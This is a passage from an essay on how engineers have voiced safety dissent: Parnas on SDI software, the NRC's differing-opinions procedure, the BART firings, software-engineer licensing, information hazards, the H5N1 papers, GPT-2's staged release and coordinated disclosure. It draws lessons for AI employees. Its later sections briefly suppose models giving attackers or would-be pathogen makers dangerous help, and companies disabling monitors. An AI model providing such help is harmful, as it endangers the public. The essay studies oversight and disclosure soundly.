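Like the DC-10's latches, the torus was a part that engineers could check and plant owners could strengthen. The three engineers may not have caused the changes, since regulators had doubted the design before them. In 2011 three Mark I reactors at Fukushima in Japan melted down and released radioactivity, which brought the GE engineers back into the news. That accident happened after a tsunami knocked out the power that kept the reactors cool, a different problem from the steam loads of the 1970s.

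### Parnas and the software nobody could trust

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, was to find missiles in flight, tell warheads from decoys and shoot the warheads and missiles down, partly from orbit. Computers would have to run the battle. In 1985 the Pentagon office in charge asked nine scientists to advise, for $1,000 a day, on the computing, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985).

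One of them, David Parnas of the University of Victoria, resigned on 28 June 1985 and enclosed eight short essays, which two journals later printed in full. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) stressed that he did not object to military work in general, and he had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft. His argument can be set out in five steps.

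1. Engineers can trust a bridge after testing it at a few loads, because a small change in the load makes only a small change in the bridge. Software gives no such assurance. One altered input can send a program down a path that nobody has ever run, and a large program has far too many states to try them all.
2. Programmers therefore make software reliable by trial and error. They test it, release it once new errors turn up slowly enough, and repair it as users find more. Parnas mentions debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.
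3. Missile defence would not allow this. Nobody could test the system realistically short of a nuclear war. The enemy would choose the decoys and flight paths, could change them on the day, and would destroy an unknown part of the network. The war would last 30 to 90 minutes, which leaves no time for repairs.
4. Other methods could not make up for the lack of trial and error. The mathematical proofs of correctness that Parnas had seen covered programs of under 500 lines, and a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Here nobody could write a specification they trusted. Good design methods helped, but they depended on experience with similar systems, and there were none.
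5. So "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

In this last step, Parnas argued that nobody could know beforehand whether the software would work, and that a government that can't rely on its missile defence will not give up its missiles. He accepted that the software might work. Thiokol's engineers had made much the same argument about a joint at 31°F, though their launch could have been postponed until a warmer day.

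He had some evidence for the fourth step from his own work. In 1977 the Navy asked him to rebuild one real-time program using the best academic methods. He and his sponsors expected the project to take two to four years, but it was still under way when he resigned. He was equally unimpressed by the artificial intelligence of the time, which mostly meant rules of thumb copied from human experts. He doubted that there were any human experts at distinguishing warheads from decoys in flight.

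### The panel's answer

The rest of the panel carried on, and the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) appeared that December. Its members concluded that the software was within reach of technology that could be developed "within the next several years". They thanked Parnas and accepted much of his case, even though their conclusion seems to contradict his. They agreed that the software would contain errors and that a full-scale test was impossible, and they did not expect proofs, automatic programming or artificial intelligence to be enough. They also judged the contractors' designs they had seen to be infeasible, because the software would be too complex and nobody could test it adequately. The contractors had treated battle management as an extra that would make up less than five percent of the cost.

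The group disagreed with Parnas about what had to be built. Parnas had reasoned about one enormous program in which everything depended on everything else. The group proposed small battle groups of satellites that would choose their own targets using data from their own sensors, with a central command to authorise firing. Two satellites would sometimes shoot at the same missile. In the group's preliminary simulations of the first minutes of an attack, this took about 20 percent more shots than perfect coordination would. The members thought the extra shots were acceptable because the software would be simpler.

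A decentralised design would also make testing possible. If each group works independently, engineers can test one and infer how the whole system will perform. The members pointed out that Americans already reasoned this way about their own missiles, which nobody had ever fired all at once. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners expect about four in five to hit in a war.

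That inference depends heavily on the word "independently". Suppose there are 1,000 weapons, each with an 80 percent chance of working. If they fail independently, the number that work will usually be within about 25 of 800. If the failures all come from one shared fault, the average is still 800, but there is a one-in-five chance that none will work. Satellites with similar software and sensors could easily fail together when they meet the same unfamiliar decoy. The group proposed having different companies build different parts, but it also wanted research on how often separate teams of programmers make the same mistakes, so it did not think the matter settled. It conceded that some of the mid-flight coordination would be hard to test directly and that testing it would depend on simulation, which can only include attacks that somebody has thought of.

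The two sides also had different goals in mind. Parnas judged the programme against Reagan's promise, while the group expected early versions only to make Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed, which even an unreliable defence can do. Its report is a good answer to the claim that no useful system was possible, but a much weaker one on whether anyone could have trusted such a system enough to give up their own nuclear missiles.

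Each side questioned the other's motives. Parnas wrote that every member of the panel stood to profit if the programme continued, and some supporters thought its critics were speaking beyond their competence to help a political campaign. *Statement on SDI* (1985) quoted a report in the journal Science that Parnas's resignation had exposed a controversy among computer scientists. By September, his essays were in a White House staff file, as listed in the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985 (3/6)* (1985). The United States never built the system, so no event showed who was right.

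Parnas gave the public an argument, not a hidden fact. Everything the panel had discussed together was unclassified, so any programmer could go through the argument step by step and say where it failed. He told Peace Magazine, in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), that he felt the public was being misled and did not want to take part. The rest of the panel had heard the argument and were not convinced, so it probably fell short of De George's fourth condition, which requires convincing evidence. Parnas would then be free to speak but not obliged to. That seems sensible for a dispute among experts, but it leaves the decision to the dissenter's conscience and gives nobody a duty to answer.

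### A procedure for disagreeing

The NRC did create such a duty, at least towards its own staff. In 1978 it issued for comment *A Survey of Policies and Procedures*, on handling what it called differing professional opinions. Under the rules in NRC (2023), any employee or contractor, with a few exceptions, can challenge a position the agency has already adopted on a technical, legal or policy matter. A separate "non-concurrence" process covers drafts. People normally have to try informal discussion before filing a form that describes the agency's position, their own, and the consequences they expect if the agency doesn't change its position. They can't file anonymously, but a manager can file for someone who wants to stay unnamed.

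A panel, usually of three people, reviews the opinion. The dissenter may supply a list from which one member is chosen. The chair is a senior official, normally from a different office, and as far as possible nobody who helped form the disputed position takes part. The panel and the dissenter agree on a written summary of the issues. The panel should ignore the dissenter's qualifications and "possible motives", so a panel following this rule would have disregarded the GE engineers' evening classes.

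The panel only advises. The head of the office that produced the disputed document usually makes the decision, which is the procedure's most obvious weakness. An employee who loses can appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some cases, the commissioners, but a contractor cannot. Either way, the dissenter has to do the work that follows from the decision but can still go to the agency's Inspector General or to Congress.

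While a case is open, its papers stay inside the agency. After it closes, the agency keeps the opinion, the panel's report and the decision for 30 years. The agency asks the dissenter whether they want the file considered for public release, but management decides what to release. Members of the public can also request the file under the Freedom of Information Act.

Staff have used the procedure to dispute risks before any disaster. At the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days with one generator. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) recounts that the owner asked for 21 days and then 62, the agency agreed, and staff filed differing opinions. The reactor had not needed the missing generator, so the argument was about how much risk to accept for two months. Staff could get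 a written answer without waiting for a failure or persuading their colleagues.

Reviews of the procedure have repeatedly examined how the agency treats the people who use it. The NRC's *Differing professional opinions* records that a 1987 panel reviewed old cases to find employees whose dissent had made a significant contribution. In 2001 NRC managers asked another panel for a similar review to find contributors whom the agency might not have adequately recognised. The 2023 rules were partly a response to a 2018 study of reprisals and staff members' fear of speaking up.

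The NRC's Differing Views Program has also been criticised as slow. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), staff start about ten or fewer formal cases a year, including non-concurrences. The agency aimed to settle each differing professional opinion within 135 business days but sometimes took longer. Its executive director, Mike King, called its record "pretty slow" and said many of the issues were not very significant for safety. In March 2026 the agency cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days, freed reviewers from their other work, and began ranking cases by their importance for safety. Two trials took an average of 7.5 days, but both were non-concurrences, not differing professional opinions.

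A quick answer is valuable to someone who thinks the danger is close. Ranking cases by importance is riskier. It works when everyone roughly agrees how bad a problem would be and disagrees about the remedy. With a speculative risk, the dispute is usually about how important the risk is, so a reviewer who ranks the case low has largely decided it before the panel meets.

### What carries over to AI

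These cases make it hard to argue that an engineer must wait for a damaged part or a consensus before warning anyone. Parnas had neither, yet his former colleagues answered him in detail. But he could publish his whole argument. An AI employee may be unable to, because the evidence belongs to the company or because publishing it would be dangerous. When readers have to take more of an argument on trust, they look harder at motives, as reporters did in 1976.

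The GE engineers could also take their warnings to a regulator that had reactor specialists on its staff and the power to make plant owners strengthen a torus. The regulator was never perfectly neutral, as Hendrie's 1972 memo suggests, and E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* reports that President Trump has since fired a commissioner and required White House review of its draft rules. Still, its engineers could judge a technical claim without relying on GE.

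The procedure for differing opinions is the easiest part to copy, since a company could adopt it without a new law. But the GE engineers could not have used it, because they disagreed with the manufacturer and the procedure only covered disagreements with the regulator. In an AI company's version, the manager with the final say would probably also have a product to release, so the company would need to give that decision to someone else. It would also need to state its own position on the risk in writing, so that employees had something definite to dispute.

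## 1998 to 2019: Computing decides against licensing its engineers

An employer that sets up a procedure for dissent can also abolish it. The state issues professional licences, so a licence should give an engineer some standing that the employer doesn't control. AI developers have no licence, and people who doubt the comparison with engineering conclude that developers lack a duty and a protection that the engineers had. That conclusion assumes that the engineers in the famous cases were licensed and that their licences helped them.

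### What a licence is supposed to do

Each US state has a board that licenses professional engineers based on their education, exams and work experience. *2025 Squared* (2026), from NCEES, the national council of these boards, says licensed engineers must safeguard the public's health, safety and welfare. An engineer whose manager wants them to keep quiet can answer that this duty outranks the employer's wishes.

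Engineers can also cite a code of ethics. Under the 1970s code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), as Unger quotes it in *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, engineers were to treat their duty to the public as "paramount" and notify the proper authority of any danger they observed. State boards can discipline licensed engineers who violate their ethical codes, as the trade magazine ENR points out. If a state's rules include a duty to report danger, its board can therefore punish an engineer for staying silent. That threat helps an engineer who wants to object, because even an unsympathetic manager understands "I could lose my licence".

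NSPE quotes the engineer Mike Conzett, who thinks licensure makes engineers use their "ethical muscle" each time they sign. But refusing to sign stops a project only if nobody else can sign instead. The Los Angeles Times' *Reassessment of Role* reports that Allan McDonald refused to sign Thiokol's authorisation before the Challenger launch, and that his superiors signed it instead. A licensing law can limit who is allowed to sign in an engineer's place.

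### Three engineers at BART

The best test of what a profession can do for a dissenter is the case of the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a new commuter railway in San Francisco whose trains ran at up to 80 miles an hour under automatic control. Westinghouse won the $26 million contract for the control system in 1967. Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer at BART, spent ten months with the Westinghouse group responsible for it and came away with serious doubts. He wrote his superiors five memos, the earliest in April 1969, and predicted in one report that failures would stop a train every three and a half hours on average once the system was in full operation. Max Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with him, also wrote memos, and his managers warned him not to become a "troublemaker". Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer in another department, complained about how BART and its consulting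 engineers were supervising installation and testing.

In November 1971 the three took their concerns in confidence to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board of directors. Helix gave a report to the rest of the board and then told the press. Gordon Friedlander, who covered BART for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports that Hjortsvang had thought this was the worst thing that could happen to their proposals. At a public meeting in late February 1972 the board backed management, by ten votes to two in most accounts. Management worked out who had talked to Helix, and in early March told the three to resign or be fired. They refused, and BART fired them without giving written reasons.

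They lost their jobs for giving an internal warning, even though they had followed De George's first steps closely and it was a director who went public.

On 2 October 1972, three weeks after BART began carrying passengers, a short circuit in a transistor corrupted a speed command. A train accelerated when it should have slowed and overran the station at Fremont, injuring several people. Unger's *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* treats this as decisive confirmation of the engineers' concerns, which seems a little strong. Their main complaints were about supervision, testing and reliability, and a single faulty component is weak evidence for any of these. A panel of three distinguished engineers, commissioned by the State Senate, provided better confirmation when it found that the engineering of the train control was below par.

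### What the professional societies did

Bruder was a licensed professional engineer and a member of the California Society of Professional Engineers. Just before the board meeting, he phoned the society's president, William Jones. Society members investigated and concluded that the three had acted in the public interest. BART's top managers refused to meet them. In June 1972 the society sent a report to the State Senate, and the legislature began its own investigation.

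In November some of the society's officers, including Jones, accused its investigators in the local chapter of unethical conduct, citing a rule against criticising other engineers. The society's board rejected the charge and commended the chapter. But by the end of the year the society was no longer active in the case, apparently under pressure from members who worked for BART's consulting firms.

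The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) moved more slowly but went further. Unger, who later helped to write its first modern ethics code, told the engineers' story in an IEEE newsletter in September 1973. By then the engineers were suing BART for $885,000. On 9 January 1975 the IEEE filed a brief with the court. The brief took no position on the facts, but urged the court to rule that an engineer's employment contract contains an implied promise to protect public safety, and that an employer who fires the engineer for keeping that promise breaks the contract.

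BART soon offered a settlement, and the engineers took it because they were short of money and unsure of winning. They had also weakened their case by falsely telling management that they were not behind Helix's intervention. They settled before the court could rule, so they gave up the chance of a legal precedent. Unger gives the reported sum as $75,000, while the Los Angeles Times gives it as about $75,000 each.

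The IEEE's argument depended on an ethical obligation, not a licence, so a programmer could have used it as well as Bruder could. But the argument had limits. In 1980 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled against Grace Pierce, a doctor at a drug company who had objected to testing a medicine with a high saccharin content. The court accepted that a professional code can sometimes express a public policy that employers must respect. But scientists disagreed at the time about whether saccharin caused cancer, and with the risk itself in dispute, belonging to one of the oldest licensed professions did not help her much.

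### A code without sanctions

After BART, the IEEE set up a Member Conduct Committee in 1978 to discipline members who broke the code of ethics and support members whose employers punished them for following it. That year the committee recommended support for Virginia Edgerton, who had lost her job after trying to stop a new police dispatch system from degrading New York's 911 service. It was then almost inactive for 18 years and disciplined one person in that time. Unger attributes the lack of requests for support to a lack of publicity, since most members did not know that the code or the committee existed.

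An ethics hotline that opened in August 1996 showed that engineers did want help. It received one or two inquiries a week, mostly by email. One engineer reported that a misplaced valve on his company's respirator could expose infants to dangerously high lung pressure. Another said his group was so late with software for monitoring intensive care patients that it planned to cut back on testing. Volunteers gave advice and in two cases suggested applying to the conduct committee, which recommended support both times.

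The IEEE's executive committee closed the hotline after a year because its lawyers and insurance committee feared lawsuits, though nobody had sued. Unger, who chaired the ethics committee and was not neutral, found that the American accountants' institute took over 7,000 ethics calls a year without a lawsuit. An IEEE task force was quoted about $5,000 a year for $1 million of insurance cover and recommended reopening the line, but the executive committee refused.

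According to IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*, the IEEE stopped all ethics support in 1998. In 2005 its board barred the committee from "employee-employer disputes", a rule Elden (2015) quotes in *An Input to the Task Force To Restore IEEE Ethics Advice*. Elden, who campaigned against the rule, also notes that the engineer was already out of work in all three major cases where the IEEE had helped. ETHW's *Professionalism and Ethics Interview of Walter Elden* dates the return of advice and support to 2022.

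A code of ethics without sanctions can still help a dissenter. The BART engineers' allies used one to persuade strangers to investigate and to offer a court a reason to rule for the engineers. But such a code puts no pressure on an engineer who would rather keep quiet. It also depends on an engineering society willing to enforce it, whose members include the managers and contractors a dissenter is accusing.

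### Texas issues licences and the ACM objects

Since 1937, anyone in Texas who used "engineer" as a professional title had needed a licence. In June 1998 the state's board added software engineers to its list of specialities, making Texas the first state to license them. The board asked the two main computing societies, the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), to help define an exam.

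In May 1999 the ACM's council voted to oppose licensing as premature, and in June 2000 it withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society that it thought had drifted into promoting licences. *Not Now, Not Like This* and *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers* (2002), both in Communications of the ACM, give its reasons.

- Nobody knew how to write a test that would do the job. The Texas board wanted licences in order to assure public safety, but there was no agreed way to check that a program was sound. "We do not have building codes for programs," the council's explanation put it.
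- The public would read a licence as a promise that its holder could produce reliable software, and the field was too immature to promise that.
- Candidates would have to study subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, at the expense of more relevant ones.
- The Texas scheme covered consultants but not the employees of companies that made safety-critical systems, so it would do little for safety.

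Some council members also suspected the licensing bodies of wanting control over a growing field and the fees that came with it.

The ACM's own advisers were divided. Some thought that states would license software engineers whatever the ACM did, so it should help them do it well. A reader repeated this view in *Forum*, in Communications of the ACM. Other advisers hoped that licensing would push the field to mature. In *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers*, also in Communications of the ACM, an adviser to the Texas board thought that taking part had been worthwhile, because the board had at first treated software as a branch of electrical engineering and had come to see that this was wrong.

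The first two objections are the strongest. They resemble Parnas's earlier argument about missile defence, that nobody should claim confidence in software without a way to justify that confidence. The last is really an objection to the exemption for company employees, and a state could meet it by removing the exemption.

Hardly anyone wanted the licence. By May 2002 Texas had 44 licensed software engineers, even with a rule that let people with at least 12 or 16 years' experience, depending on their degree, skip the exams. Two Rice University professors who had opposed licensing concluded in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, published in Communications of the ACM, that four years of it had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". They also reported that no student had asked them about licensing.

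Texas closed the experience-only route in 2006. The NSPE, the Texas board and two IEEE bodies then developed a national exam in software engineering, which was first given in 2013. NCEES, which ran the exam once a year, counted 81 candidates over the first five sittings and 19 registrations for April 2018. Its policy was to review any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates at two sittings in a row. In April 2017 software engineering had 15, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 55 for naval architecture, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). NCEES gave the exam for the last time in April 2019.

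One obstacle was that candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam. IEEE-USA InSight notes that many competent software engineers had the wrong background for it. Tim Miller, who ran the council's exams, gave a more basic reason. It was hard to get people to take the exam if the boards were not regulating software engineering. The Rice professors credited the ACM with checking the trend towards licensing, but a licence that few jobs required would probably have attracted few candidates even with the ACM's support.

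### Were the famous engineers licensed?

Most American engineers are not licensed. In 1978, between the DC-10 and Challenger disasters, about 30 percent of the country's roughly one million practising engineers held a licence. The share in manufacturing was probably lower, since most people who seek licences are civil engineers.

The main reason is the industrial exemption, which lets manufacturers' engineers work without a licence. Design World describes one version, which covers engineers at private firms that sell their products outside the state. In Machine Design's *Getting Rid of Engineering Licensing-Exemption Law* (2022), Stuart Walesh, an engineer who campaigns against such exemptions, counts some form of exemption law in every state except Oklahoma and Arkansas. NSPE finds exemptions, to varying degrees, in 53 states and territories.

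The exemption covered some of the best-known cases. Walesh notes in *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk* (Machine Design) that the organisations behind the Pinto and Challenger did not have to put licensed engineers in charge. They could still employ some, so this doesn't show who had a licence. *Finding Aid for the Roger and Roberta Boisjoly NASA Challenger disaster collection* (Boyd, Gonaver and Perez, 2010) lists certificates of membership in the National Academy of Forensic Engineers from 1990, but nothing that shows Roger Boisjoly was licensed in 1986. Bruder is the only one of these dissenters who clearly had a licence, and BART fired him along with his two colleagues.

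So the missing licence explains much less than it first appears to. People who think Boisjoly was right to object point to what he knew about the seals and what would happen to the crew if the seals failed. Neither reason depends on a licence, and both can apply to someone who tests AI models. Licensing would matter more if the engineers could have stopped a launch or a production line by refusing to sign, but the law didn't require their employers to get a licensed engineer's signature.

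Walesh draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts, that the disasters happened partly because no licensed engineer was in charge. Walesh may be right, but most manufacturers are exempt, so most manufacturing disasters would happen at exempt companies even if licences made no difference. A list of disasters leaves out the work that went safely, just as a plot of O-ring damage can leave out the undamaged flights. Testing the claim would require comparing accident rates in similar work with and without licensed engineers in charge. ENR, which favours licences for deepwater drilling, concedes that licensed engineers have also made fatal mistakes.

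### Whether to license AI developers

The most useful model for AI is narrower than a licence for everyone who writes code. NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) would require a licence only of engineers "in responsible charge" of work that could affect public health, safety or welfare, meaning those who direct it. Walesh suggests the federal government could impose such a rule on aircraft and car design, overriding state exemptions. An equivalent for AI might require a licensed person to approve the release of a powerful model. That person would have a duty to refuse if the testing was inadequate, and the company could not get a more agreeable manager to sign instead. Bruder had a licence but no power to withhold approval of BART's trains.

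The ACM's 1999 objections apply almost fully to this proposal. Developers still can't predict a general-purpose model's behaviour well enough for anyone to certify that it is safe, and a licensed signature might reassure the public more than it should. A licence that certified conduct instead of the product would partly meet these objections. A doctor's licence doesn't guarantee a cure, and a board could discipline an AI developer for hiding test results or skipping agreed tests without having to decide whether the model was dangerous. But this needs an agreed list of tests, and AI has no equivalent of building codes to provide one.

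Disagreement among experts causes a further problem. If half the field thinks a risk is real and half thinks it fanciful, a board can hardly punish a developer for failing to report it, and could more easily punish one who did. A developer could cite a licence in support of a warning, but could also lose the licence for giving it. The officers in California used a professional rule against their own chapter, and an AI company could likewise complain to a board that a former employee had broken confidentiality or spoken beyond their competence.

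The Rice professors' point about software, that companies rather than individuals build the systems that affect public safety, also applies to AI. Large teams train frontier models, and there may be no single member who understands enough of the work to answer for it. The laws of 2025 and 2026 that protect AI staff who give warnings don't require them to hold a licence, and they provide no equivalent of an engineer's signature.

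A regulator could get part of the signature's effect without licensing anyone. In 1986 Dale Bridenbaugh, one of the three engineers who had left General Electric, told the Los Angeles Times that agencies such as NASA could ask a contractor during a safety review to identify any technical disputes. On the night before Challenger's launch, that would have put the engineers' near-unanimous opposition on the record. A regulator could similarly require an AI company to name the person who approved a release and anyone who had declined to. Managers could still overrule the person who declined, but the regulator would know they had done so.

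## 2011 to 2026: Evidence that is dangerous to publish

A regulator could publish the name of every employee who declined to approve a model's release without telling an attacker anything useful. Engineers in the shuttle and aircraft cases could have been almost as open with their evidence. Boisjoly could have given a newspaper all his measurements, because knowing that a cold O-ring seals slowly gives no one a way to harm a shuttle. Evidence of a faulty latch was a little more sensitive, but a saboteur would have needed access to the aircraft to use it.

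Employees of AI companies can't always publish their evidence safely. Suppose one of them finds that a model will help a beginner break into a hospital's computers, or get past a step at which people trying to grow a dangerous pathogen usually fail. The most convincing evidence is a record of the conversation, and anyone who reads the record gets the same help. Evidence that meets De George's fourth condition, by convincing a reasonable and impartial observer, may therefore be the most dangerous to publish. But an employee could meet the condition without publishing the record, by showing it to someone who can judge it and keep it private.

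### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) lists many ways that spreading true information can cause harm or help someone cause it. Five of these hazards matter for warnings about AI.

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Merely showing that something is possible can make other people more likely to try it and succeed.
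- An attention hazard comes from pointing at information that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has a great many methods to search through, and a prominent warning about one of them shortens the search.
- An intellectual property hazard is the risk that a rival firm will learn what a company knows and gain on it.
- An embarrassment hazard is the risk that awkward facts will damage someone's reputation.

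Intellectual property and embarrassment hazards mainly threaten the company, while the other three can threaten anyone. A manager who calls a document hazardous might mean any of the five. An employee has good reason to keep quiet about a pathogen, but much less reason to keep quiet about something that would embarrass the company.

Secrecy can also create an attention hazard. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

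### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands submitted a paper on H5N1 bird flu to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*. H5N1 rarely spreads from person to person, but it had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it. Both teams had altered the virus so that it spread more easily between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for humans. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, Fouchier told the press that the altered virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

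The US government sought advice from its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, whose members had security clearances. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) recounts that in December 2011 all 23 members recommended removing key parts of both papers and giving them only to researchers who needed them. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the main reason was that the expected benefits for vaccines, treatments and wild bird monitoring did not justify the security risk. The journals agreed, though they had no legal duty to comply. *Science* agreed on the condition that the government produce a written plan for getting the details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

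In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues began a planned 60-day pause in this kind of experiment. The pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva produced a letter from 22 scientists and health officials in 11 countries who wanted both papers published in full. The government then asked the board to look at revised versions.

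The board reversed itself at the end of March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that members voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. In a statement quoted by MDedge, the members said the data did "not appear to provide information that would immediately enable misuse". Fouchier had explained in February that the altered virus spread less easily and was less deadly than the first press reports had suggested. The members had also seen unpublished data on the spread of the disease and further security information, according to NIH. Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May.

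Ken Berns, a board member, gave Holtcamp a more practical reason. The board had found that "they couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international way to send the details to people who needed them and no agency would take on the job. So the board had recommended limited disclosure before anyone had built a channel for it. By then the two manuscripts were already finished, which made them very hard to contain.

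An AI employee with a dangerous result could easily be in the same position. A company or government that wants employees to keep such details out of the newspapers needs to set up another place to report them, staffed by people cleared to read them, before the first case arrives. The reversal also shows the value of reviewers who can change their minds. The board's first advice rested partly on an alarming impression that Fouchier had helped to create, and its members corrected it within four months because they could question the researchers and read the full data.

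### GPT-2 and the cost of warning early

OpenAI tried limited disclosure in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest version. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI staff and outside colleagues explained that the company feared people would use the larger versions to generate fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. The first release had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Over the next nine months, OpenAI released versions with 355 million, 774 million and finally 1.5 billion parameters.

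*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-2 to give people time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and get used to the technology. By the later releases, OpenAI had found minimal evidence of misuse. But GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, so this doesn't show that the delay worked.

GPT-2 did not produce the predicted flood of machine-written fakery. Later models write far better, and people do use them for fake news sites, fraudulent emails and spam. OpenAI was mostly wrong about GPT-2 but largely right about where the technology was going. That record is awkward for anyone giving the next warning, because critics can cite GPT-2 as a false alarm and OpenAI can answer only that its warning was early. During the months when OpenAI withheld the largest version, outsiders could not properly test whether the warning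 was justified.

Staged release also depends on the model not leaking. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, first offering access through its own servers. Somebody leaked the model itself 12 days later.

### How security researchers report a flaw

People who find flaws in software have faced this problem for decades. If they publish at once, criminals can use the flaw before anyone repairs it, but if they tell only the company that made the software, it may do nothing. Most now follow a compromise called coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

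1. The finder confirms that the flaw is real and writes down how to reproduce it, without trying it on other people's systems.
2. The finder reports it privately to the maker. If the flaw affects many companies' products, or the maker doesn't answer, the finder can go to a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.
3. The finder and the maker agree on a date for going public. Ninety days is a common choice.
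4. The maker writes a repair, and the finder often checks it.
5. On the agreed date the maker releases the repair, and both sides announce which products have the flaw, how serious it is and what users should do. They may hold back the technical details until most users have installed the repair.
6. If the maker has done nothing by the deadline, the finder can publish anyway.

Anthropic went through much the same steps in 2026 with HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. HAWK had been open to scrutiny since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens the scheme. The newsletter qtonicquantum reports that Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and coordinated publication with them. The designers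 withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the attack became public in July. No working system depended on HAWK, so withdrawing it was enough.

The procedure works because it has a deadline. Under De George's third condition, an engineer must exhaust every channel inside the company, which can take as long as managers like. A deadline limits that duty to a fixed period, and the company knows from the start that it cannot end the matter by staying silent.

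Employees of AI companies can copy only part of this. The finder is usually an outsider with no obligations to the maker, whereas an employee has normally signed a confidentiality agreement and could be fired for announcing a deadline. The problem may also have no fix. A company can restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded, and no software update will make a pathogen harmless. The details of such problems stay dangerous after any deadline. An employee could still set a date for publicly announcing that a serious concern remained unanswered, while leaving the details with someone qualified to assess them.

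### Two weeks with the lattice results

In November 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders an early look at a more alarming result, new findings about lattice cryptography produced by an internal research version of its Claude model. Lattice cryptography protects messages with hard mathematical problems about regular grids of points. The main US standards for resisting future quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices with a particular structure.

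Anthropic shared the findings on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of outside cryptographers, and published them on 30 November. The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared the same day and focused on a new quantum attack on some structured lattices. If *n* is the size of each structured part, the number of operations the attack needs grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. This is far slower than exponential growth, so enlarging the parts would add much less security than cryptographers had believed. But the standards keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by using more parts. Against their smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, vastly more than earlier attacks need and far beyond any conceivable computer.

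The panel advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, but warned that people would probably improve the attack. It asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. The failed attacks matter for the same reason as the shuttle flights without O-ring damage. Three days later the US standards agency, which had assessed the results itself, announced that it remained confident in its standards (NIST, 2026).

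Outsiders put a frightening result in proportion within two weeks, but rumours spread in that time too. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports false claims on social media that someone had broken RSA, an older and very widely used method of encryption. The panel had some advantages that the reviewers of a biological result would lack. Computers had checked the proofs, and the attack was so impractical that Anthropic could publish all of it. Anthropic also wanted the review and chose when to ask for it. An employee whose managers wanted to bury a result would have had no panel to send it to without the company's permission.

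### Four kinds of disclosure

What an AI employee might reveal falls roughly into four kinds, which carry quite different dangers.

| Kind | Example | Main danger if published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous technical detail | A record of a model helping with an attack | Attackers can use it |
| Trade secret | How the company trains its models | Competitors can copy it |
| Bare fact of a capability | A model can find flaws in widely used software | Attackers learn that it is worth trying |
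| Fact about process | The company skipped a safety test or switched off a monitor | Usually only embarrassment |

Dangerous technical detail belongs with a regulator or an independent evaluator who can store it securely. A newspaper would rarely, if ever, need to print it. Trade secrets mostly concern the company's own interests, and even the employees who signed the 2024 open letter accepted that companies could protect them. Publishing some trade secrets would also endanger the public, since a training method could help a careless competitor build an equally powerful model.

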